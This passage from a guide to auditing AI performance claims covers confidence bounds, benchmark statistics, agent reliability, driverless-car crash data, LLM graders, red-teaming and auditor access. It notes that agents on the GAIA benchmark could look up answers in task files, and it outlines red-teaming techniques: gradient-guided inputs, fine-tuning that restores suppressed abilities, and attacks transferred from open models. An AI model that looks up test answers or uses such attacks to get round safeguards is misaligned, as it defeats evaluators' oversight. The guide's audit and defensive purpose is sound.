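The Wilson formula treats the 400 letters as independent. Suppose the auditor saved effort by picking 40 clinicians and taking ten letters from each. One clinician may dictate neat lists of medicines while another mentions a dose change in the middle of a long paragraph, and the tool may make the same error each time it processes a letter written that way. The tenth letter from one clinician then adds less information than a letter from a new one.

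Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if one clinician's letters are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all ten always pass or fail together. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the result:

design effect = 1 + (letters per clinician − 1) × correlation

With ten letters each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 400 letters therefore provide only as much information as 400 ÷ 1.9, or about 210, independent ones. Using 210 in the Wilson formula lowers the one-sided bound from 95.3 to 94.4 percent, so the seller fails under that rule too, although the score is still 97 percent.

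Checking more letters from the same 40 people helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred letters from each person would make 4,000 letters, equivalent to about 367 independent ones, and that equivalent number can never pass 400 however many letters the auditor reads. Four letters from each of 100 clinicians would be equivalent to about 308, with no extra scoring. The auditor also has to estimate the correlation, and 12 errors are too few to do that precisely. The score sheets should at least record who wrote each letter, so that anyone can see whether the errors are spread out or come mostly from two or three people.

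Whether to correct for the design effect depends on what the claim covers. If only 40 clinicians write letters at these clinics and the auditor samples letters from all of them, the choice of clinicians adds no random error, so the design effect does not apply to a claim about their letters from July to September. It does apply if the hospital wants to know how well the tool will work for newly hired clinicians.

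### When no errors turn up

Sellers like to report that a test found no serious failures at all. Suppose a system fails in a share q of cases, independently. The chance that n cases in a row all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

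Stanford (2026) reported on MedAgentBrief, an AI tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries. Physicians rated the potential for harm of about 110 unedited summaries. They judged that 88 had none and 21 had mild potential. One physician thought that one summary was likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. None was rated severe. If the 110 were a random sample, the rule of three would put the upper bound for severe harm at 3/110, or 2.7 percent. At a hospital that writes 1,000 discharge summaries a month, that would mean up to 27 with the potential for severe harm. The tool may be far safer than that, but it would take a larger sample to show it.

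One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The rule also assumes that reviewers would notice a failure. If they catch only half of the severe errors, 100 tests with no failures found support a bound of about 6 percent.

### Fewer than one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, describes both figures as rates of "severe"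 hallucinations.

By the rule of three, supporting such a claim takes 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 independent summaries, all checked and free of severe errors. One severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare, but a summary counts as evidence only after someone has compared it with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 comparisons would take one person 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. User complaints can't replace these comparisons, because doctors don't report errors they never notice.

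The summaries weren't independent either. Pieces Technologies (2023) said its first million summaries covered more than 72,000 patients, an average of about 14 each. A mistake in one summary may well reappear in the same patient's next one. If the correlation between one patient's summaries were 0.1, the design effect would be about 2.3, and the company would need almost 690,000 clean summaries.

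The same announcement gave a much weaker figure, a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. About 3,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations would support that. In the announcement's headline section, the rate appeared as "<.001" with no percent sign. Adding one would change one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, so small rates are safer written out in words. The company also credited the low rate partly to human supervision, so a buyer would need to ask whether errors were counted before or after people corrected them.

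Texas announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, and that its advertised figures were "likely inaccurate". The release gives no error rate measured by the state. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It told The HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that its rate was accurate under its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity, and that the industry had no common system. The settlement therefore did not establish whether the rate was accurate.

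For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a figure about its generative AI, it must disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it. WilmerHale notes that the company could instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Disclosure would help buyers a lot, because anyone who knows how many summaries the company checked and how many severe errors it found can quickly calculate the bound on the rate of severe errors. An auditor would still have to check the 300,000 summaries.

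### A fixed benchmark and the questions beyond it

The hospital has a list of real letters to sample from. Most published AI scores, however, come from benchmarks, where the questions are fixed and nobody has a list of all the questions that could have been included. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things a benchmark score might measure, *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on exactly those questions, and *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

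Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different margins of error. If a model answers 100 questions many times and always gets the same 80 right, its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent with no uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are only a sample, and the Wilson interval runs from 71 to 87 percent. Rerunning the same questions would not narrow that interval, because only new questions would add information. If a model instead has an 80 percent chance of success on every question, ten runs of the 100 questions give as much information as 1,000 separate questions, and the interval for either kind of accuracy is about 77 to 82 percent.

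Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so the evaluator has to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. Keller and colleagues do this with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version looks like this:

log(chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong answer) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

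The method estimates each AI model's ability. It treats the difficulties of the questions as random draws from a bell curve, and the spread of that curve shows how much a different set of questions might have changed the scores. Because all the models answer the same questions, each model's results help estimate how hard the questions are.

The team applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual calculation (the average score, with a margin based on the number of questions) gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Those intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed them and the mixed model narrowed them further, with little change in the estimated scores. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A seller's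 claim that its model beat a rival on the benchmark could therefore be true without giving a buyer good reason to expect better answers to new questions of the same kind.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of the models averaged about 83 percent. One task has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models' success varied more from question to question on the table problems. On the logic problems, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. A tester with a limited budget would do better to add questions to the table task, while repeated runs are more useful for the logic task.

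The estimated difficulties can also expose faults in a benchmark. If nearly every strong model fails a question, its reference answer is worth rechecking. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which the evaluator can partly check. Defining "similar questions" is harder. Benchmark writers seldom draw their questions at random from a defined population, so the population behind generalized accuracy is partly hypothetical. An auditor who reports generalized accuracy should describe that population. If the benchmark contains no clinic letters, no calculation can extend the result to them.

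### Running the same test again

Repeated runs matter even more for AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task and can go wrong at any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), examines how consistently agents repeat their successes. The first version of the study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The final version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

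The team tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In separate runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or made the agent's tools fail 20 percent of the time.

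If an agent succeeds at a task 70 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.8 percent, while the chance that all five do is 17 percent. A developer who reports the best of five attempts is using the first figure, but a customer who needs the right refund every time needs the second. A single run of the benchmark also cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30 percent of tasks from one that fails a different 30 percent each time, and this difference matters because the owner of the first agent can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

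The team scores *outcome consistency* for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, then averages the scores across tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. The team's first formula wrongly gave zero to every task whose five attempts did not all have the same result. It produced the range of 30 to 75 percent that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper* when they announced the study. Four readers spotted the mistake. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87.

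Two agents in the tracker have almost identical accuracy, 50.3 and 49.9 percent, but their outcome consistency differs, at 0.55 and 0.67. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 percent, scores 0.80 for consistency, largely because it reliably fails. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues found that, over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, tolerance of changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Most agents coped well when their tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and acknowledge that other set-ups could give quite different profiles. How to choose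 and weight the measures is also partly a matter of judgment.

Five runs are enough to expose an erratic agent, but too few to certify that an agent is dependable. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on a task will still pass all five runs 59 percent of the time. Five runs of 26 tasks also don't produce 130 independent results, because attempts at the same task are clustered, like letters from one clinician. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.6, the 130 results would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones.

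Repeating a test does not remove a bias that affects every run. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could find the correct answers in a file stored with the task and on public websites. An agent that looks up the answers will do so on repeat runs too. The team blocked access to these answers before publishing the final results.

### Failures too rare to test for

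All of these calculations treat failures as equally serious. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, observes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that formats a thousand reports badly may do less damage than one that deletes a single database, so an agent can have a low average error rate while its risk of catastrophic failure is unknown.

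The rule of three shows that testing soon becomes impractical as reliability targets rise. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues think agents need to succeed in 99.9 to 99.999 percent of cases before consistency stops being a concern. Supporting those figures takes 3,000 to 300,000 independent cases without a failure. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night.

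Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic argument about such targets in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the examiner had no strong opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify modest confidence in the next thousand and almost none in the next billion. To conclude more, the examiner needs strong beliefs based on other evidence, such as the quality of the design process or the record of similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and found none sufficient to support such targets. Mathematical proof, for example, can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

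One answer is to run many copies at once. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimates how long this would take for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

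That is the easy case, since it assumes no deaths. To measure a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. If the fleet were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them.

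### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has come close to the smaller figure by carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's rate of crashes causing any injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Its published figures imply about 183 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. With counts that large, chance can explain very little of the gap. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 percent.

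Waymo's cars had crashes with a serious injury or a death 95 percent less often than human drivers. That works out to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is a small number, the size of the reduction is uncertain, with an interval from about 85 to 99 percent, but even 85 percent is a large improvement. Waymo can show this because the human rate it compares itself with is fairly high. The same data could not show that serious crashes happen less than once in a billion miles.

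The results for single cities are weaker. In three of them Waymo had no serious crashes, and the rule of three applies.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human serious crashes per million miles | Upper 95 percent bound for Waymo | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Under 0.01 percent |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 15 percent |

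All three appear on the company's page as a 100 percent reduction. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have had about a one in seven chance of the same clean record. Austin is borderline, like the clinic letters, because the one-sided bound in the table is below the human rate but the upper limit of a two-sided interval, about 0.18, is just above it.

A larger sample does not make the comparison with human drivers fairer, and Waymo lists several difficulties with it. The company must report every crash that involves an alleged injury, while the human figures come from police reports, which miss 32 percent of injury crashes by a federal estimate. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82, so the main conclusion still holds. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, so any bias there probably favours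 the human drivers.

Waymo weights the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not the time of day, although rates are higher late at night. The human group also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo's figures therefore describe the effect of replacing average driving. They do not show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The company says good mileage data are lacking for that comparison.

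The choice of outcome matters too. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall but a higher rate in Austin. In Waymo's own data, the rate of injury crashes in Austin is 84 percent below the human rate. The two Austin results need not conflict, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, but a city official who saw only one would be misled.

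In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury and called the data "unequivocal." The figure is the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, assuming at least one injured person per crash. It is a central estimate, so the true number of crashes avoided could be lower.

The company also groups deaths with serious injuries, so the total can't be used to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. The 271 million miles were also spread across a long series of software releases. The human rates exclude freeways, so even a strong result on city streets provides no evidence about how the cars perform at freeway speed.

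## Using expert review, interviews and red-teaming as evidence

The pass rate in the clinic-letter test depends on clinicians reading the summaries and deciding which errors are serious. Auditors also interview staff, read documents, watch people work, and rely on outsiders who try to make a system fail. Such qualitative evidence is stronger when the auditor records how it was produced, because someone else can then repeat the work or challenge it.

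### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What to record | What makes it repeatable | Reasons to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of outputs | Whether outputs meet a professional standard | Each output, with every reviewer's score and reasons | Reviewers score separately, using a written guide | Reviewers often disagree, or know whose product they are scoring |
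| Staff interview | What people know and say they do | Questions, answers, date and the speaker's role | Several people answer the same questions | Managers chose the speakers or sat in |
| Walkthrough | That a procedure exists and can work | One case's path, with each person's actions | Another auditor can follow the same steps | Staff chose or prepared the case |
| Document inspection | What the organisation decided or wrote down | Version, date, writer and where the auditor got it | Another auditor can obtain the same version | It has no date, or staff wrote it for the audit |
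| Observation of users | What people did while the auditor watched | Time, place, and each action on a fixed form | Two observers fill in the form alike | People knew what the auditor hoped to see |
| Red-teaming | That a particular failure is possible | Every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones | Others can rerun the attacks on the same version | The report omits failed attempts or the limits of the search |

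Suppose the hospital tells GPs that a clinician checks every summary before it goes out. A policy document shows that managers decided on the check. In an interview, a secretary may mention that one doctor approves the whole day's batch at once, which no document would reveal. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one letter from dictation to the GP's inbox and asks each person to show what they do with it. The auditor may find that urgent letters can bypass the clinician, but can't tell from one letter how often this happens.

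The auditor can watch the clinicians to learn whether they compare each summary with its letter or just click "approve". The auditor can then check how long each review took against the times in the system's log. If clinicians spent 40 seconds on each summary during the visit but four seconds in the weeks before, the visit is poor evidence of normal practice.

### A method built on interviews

Interviews are hard to compare unless the interviewers ask the same questions and grade the answers in the same way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for outside assessors. The assessor finds the people who fill six roles, from the leaders who approved the system to members of the communities it affects. Most of them answer a common set of questions about each stage of the work, then questions specific to their role. Leaders, for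 example, explain whether they formally assessed the system's value and what alternatives without AI they considered. Those who deploy the system explain how they would know when to withdraw it.

The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and grades the system with a *maturity matrix*, a table that describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The matrix covers 41 topics in five stages. The assessor gives each topic one grade for process, based on the interviews, and one for outcomes, based on the other material. For example, a team's process for responding to harm is lagging if the team has no plan, and intermediate if the team has planned for the most likely and most serious situations, including switching the model off.

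Fixed rules turn these 82 grades into one of four overall ratings. If lack of access prevents the assessor from grading a topic, the whole system gets the lowest rating. A single "lagging" grade limits the system to the second-lowest rating at best. The rules prevent high grades from offsetting a low one, but they also mean that one mistaken grade can change the overall rating. If assessors wrongly gave "lagging" once in every 100 grades, independently, 56 percent of faultless systems would get the second-lowest rating.

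Kim and colleagues tried the method at two organisations, each with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people at a private firm about a tool for tagging business documents that the firm had already retired, and seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still in testing. The interviews revealed problems that no test of the models would have found. A leader at the firm traced the tagging tool to the business's eagerness "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

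The trials tested only half of the method, because the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documents. Under their own rules, both systems would have received the lowest rating, for inadequate access. The researchers had also used the first system to develop the matrix, and they don't report how often two assessors would choose the same grade. Six experts who saw a presentation of the method mostly thought it sound and easy to learn, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to undergo it.

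### When two experts disagree

Two clinicians rate the same 100 summaries separately, with these results:

| | Second clinician passes | Second clinician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician passes | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| First clinician fails | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 94 percent of the summaries. But both clinicians pass nearly everything, so they would often agree even if each had handed out 93 passes and 7 failures at random. The chance of two passes would be 0.93 × 0.93 and the chance of two failures 0.07 × 0.07, which add up to 0.870. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

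kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.870) ÷ (1 − 0.870), or about 0.54. If half of the summaries had been bad and the clinicians had agreed on 47 passes and 47 failures, the same 94 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. With only 100 summaries, the 95 percent interval for the kappa of 0.54 is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

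The clinicians' disagreement affects the error rate. Each clinician alone would report 7 percent, but they agree on only four of the ten summaries that either of them failed. The rate is 4 percent if an error counts only when both clinicians mark it, and 10 percent if one mark is enough. A seller who had promised no more than 5 percent would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. A confidence interval based on the number of letters does not include this uncertainty.

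Under the hospital's rule, a third clinician reviews the six disputed summaries, so the final error rate will be between 4 and 10 percent. However, the third clinician never sees the 90 summaries that both colleagues passed. The two colleagues flagged seven summaries each, four of them the same. If every flagged error is real and the clinicians miss errors independently, that overlap suggests about 7 × 7 ÷ 4 ≈ 12 errors, two more than the ten they flagged between them. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher.

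Real reviewers often agree less than these two. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, seven junior doctors scored AI summaries of 31 calls about heart attack patients. Pairs of doctors gave the same score 62 percent of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.19.

A precise scoring guide can help. For *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, researchers condensed 43 criteria into 12 items and had five doctors who had not helped write them try them out on 20 summaries. Reviewers should also write down their reasons. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons gave 150 ratings for correctness, and 35 were in the bottom two grades. Of those 35, 26 came from cases that at first looked like mistakes in counting the days since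 the operation. If the reasons are recorded, an auditor can check whether those apparent mistakes are real before accepting the overall score.

### AI models as graders

Clinicians' time is expensive, so testers increasingly have a language model do the marking, which is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used it. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent in the 13 studies compared on that measure, with a median of 83 percent. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies compared on it. Measured agreement can also depend heavily on how the experts' judgments are combined. One LLM judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time.

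A fairer standard for an AI grader is how well people agree with each other on the same material. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people and an AI grader labelled the same responses. The grader agreed with the people 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the kappas between AI graders and a panel of five experts were 0.77 to 0.84 on three measures, and on each measure the kappa was within the range for pairs of experts.

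But good average agreement can hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) concerns chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three AI graders had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The vote also did no better than the best single grader, which had a kappa of 0.75.

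AI graders may also favour some products over others. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI grader gave work produced with OpenAI's GPT models an average of 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52. For work produced with Anthropic's Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The AI grader scored both higher than the human raters did, and it gave GPT a lead more than twice as large. Li and colleagues warn that a grader from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots.

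Even an impartial grader can distort an error rate. Suppose an AI grader passes 99 percent of the good clinic-letter summaries but catches only 40 percent of the bad ones. If the tool makes a serious error in 10 percent of its summaries, the grader will pass 0.90 × 99 + 0.10 × 60 = 95.1 percent of them, and the tool will seem to meet the 95 percent the seller promised. The grader would still agree with the clinicians on 93 percent of summaries.

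Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have used since 1978:

true pass rate = (raw pass rate + share of bad caught − 1) ÷ (share of good passed + share of bad caught − 1)

In this example, (0.951 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.90, which is correct. To use the formula, the auditor needs a sample that both the clinicians and the AI grader have marked, with enough bad summaries in it. Suppose the clinicians mark 120 summaries and find 12 bad ones, of which the grader caught five. The share of bad summaries the grader catches could then be anywhere from 19 to 68 percent. Even if the other figures were exact, the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 79 to 94 percent. The clinicians' 120 marks alone give a narrower range, 83 to 94 percent, so having this weak grader mark thousands more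 summaries would not have helped. Lee and colleagues also show that an AI grader gives a more reliable estimate than human marks alone only if it is good at recognising both good and bad summaries.

An auditor cannot assume that the correction carries over to another product. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For one grader, it was 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. Applying one model's correction to both can give a wrong result, with high statistical confidence, about which model is better, as it did in Fiedler's data. The hospital would therefore need new human marks for version 4.2 of its tool, or for a rival's product.

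### Red-teaming and searches that find nothing

*Red-teaming* is a search for a system's failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. If the seller of the clinic-letter tool claims that the tool never puts one patient's details into another patient's summary, one authenticated failure disproves the claim. To authenticate it, the red team needs the exact letter, the version and settings, the complete output, and a log showing that the output came from the tool and that nobody edited it. The failure does not have to happen again on a second run, because language models can answer the same input differently.

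The share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the red team picks inputs it expects to cause trouble.

When a red team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. The rule of three does not apply, because the attacks are not a random sample of cases. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking that a serious flaw is as likely as not. If the team would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 to 17 percent. If the team would find it only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 44 percent.

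That detection rate depends on the team's effort and skill and on how much of the system it covers. The auditor can estimate it by having someone plant known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. For a clean result to carry weight, the report should state:

- the version, settings and safeguards, and exactly what counted as a failure
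- the team's access, such as whether it could read the tool's instructions or only submit letters
- how many people took part, their relevant skills, and the hours and computing power they used
- the types of attack, the number of attempts at each, and how the team changed its approach when one failed
- near misses, and how the team decided whether an attack had worked
- what the team did not try, and who set those limits

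In the pilot of the ARIA research programme, NIST (2025) used a questionnaire to ask red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort a success took, and whether they had changed strategy. The questionnaire had no questions about their experience or the hours they spent.

An unpublished report gives outsiders no evidence for or against claims about an AI system. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems at a two-day ARIA event in October 2024. The results were still unpublished when the article appeared.

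### NIST's ARIA pilot

Red-teamers, ordinary users and scripted tests can give different impressions of the same product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot, ARIA 0.1, that combined all three. Five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models. NIST set three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning travel.

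NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses model testing to check the capabilities that a developer claims, red-teaming to put the application under stress, and field testing to examine how people interact with it in regular use. Model testing used scripted prompts, with three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. The red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by recommending a dish with a forbidden ingredient. Withholding permitted information also counted as a failure, so an application could not succeed by refusing to answer. The field testers simply used the applications for the same tasks.

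Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results in a *measurement tree*, a diagram in which each score summarises the scores below it. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. For red-teaming and field testing, the score is the average of the annotators' and the testers' ratings. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three kinds of testing, so a good result in one cannot offset a bad result in another.

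| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each kind of testing produced the worst score for one of the three applications. An auditor who used only scripted prompts would have thought the travel planner almost free of risk, and one who used only field testing would have missed the meal planner's worst results.

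The scores are not precise enough to support a claim. They have no confidence intervals, and both NIST and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank the applications, which did different tasks. NIST also decided which questions counted towards the score only after the testing, whereas an audit should fix this in advance. In about 15 percent of their initial judgments, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

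The meal planner shows how an auditor can investigate a conflict between methods. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for its poor score in model testing. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The annotators also read the field testers' conversations, so their ratings help separate these explanations. They rated the application's basic functionality much worse on the scripted prompts (9.00) than in the field conversations (1.88), so users missing faults cannot explain most of that gap. The difference probably lies in the prompts or in how the application handled them, although eight prompts are too few to be sure.

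## Securing access, independence and the right system to test

A hospital can send letters to the clinic-letter tool and read the summaries it returns. Unless the seller cooperates, the hospital can't find out which model wrote them, what instructions that model had, or whether the tool it tested is the one its clinics now use. What an auditor can conclude therefore depends largely on terms the parties settle before testing, including who pays and who decides what to publish.

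### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it. *Outside-the-box* access covers records of how people built, tested and deployed the system. Auditors can also interview staff and visit the premises.

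| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | That a failure exists, or how often failures occur in a random sample | Whether untried inputs cause other failures, and why |
| Interface with logs and adjustable settings | Which part of the system caused a failure, and what the model does without its safeguards | Whether the logs are complete and the live product has the same settings |
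| Model internals | Whether the model has hidden abilities, or holds information it could misuse | How it behaves inside the full product |
| Training and development records | Whether test questions leaked into training, and what the developer's own tests found | Whether the records are accurate |
| Staff and premises | How people make decisions in practice, and what unclear records mean | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

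Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with claims that something never happens. An AI system accepts so many inputs that any finite test leaves most of them untried, so an auditor can find a failure from outputs alone but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can look for pandering across many conversations. An auditor with white-box access can also train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't keeping the information it would need to pander. But a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

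Access to the weights also makes the search for failures faster. Instead of guessing, a program can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer. Testers can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples, which can bring back abilities that its safety training had only suppressed. Outsiders can partly make up for their lack of access by developing attacks on open models, whose weights anyone can download, since these attacks sometimes work on closed models too. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began that way.

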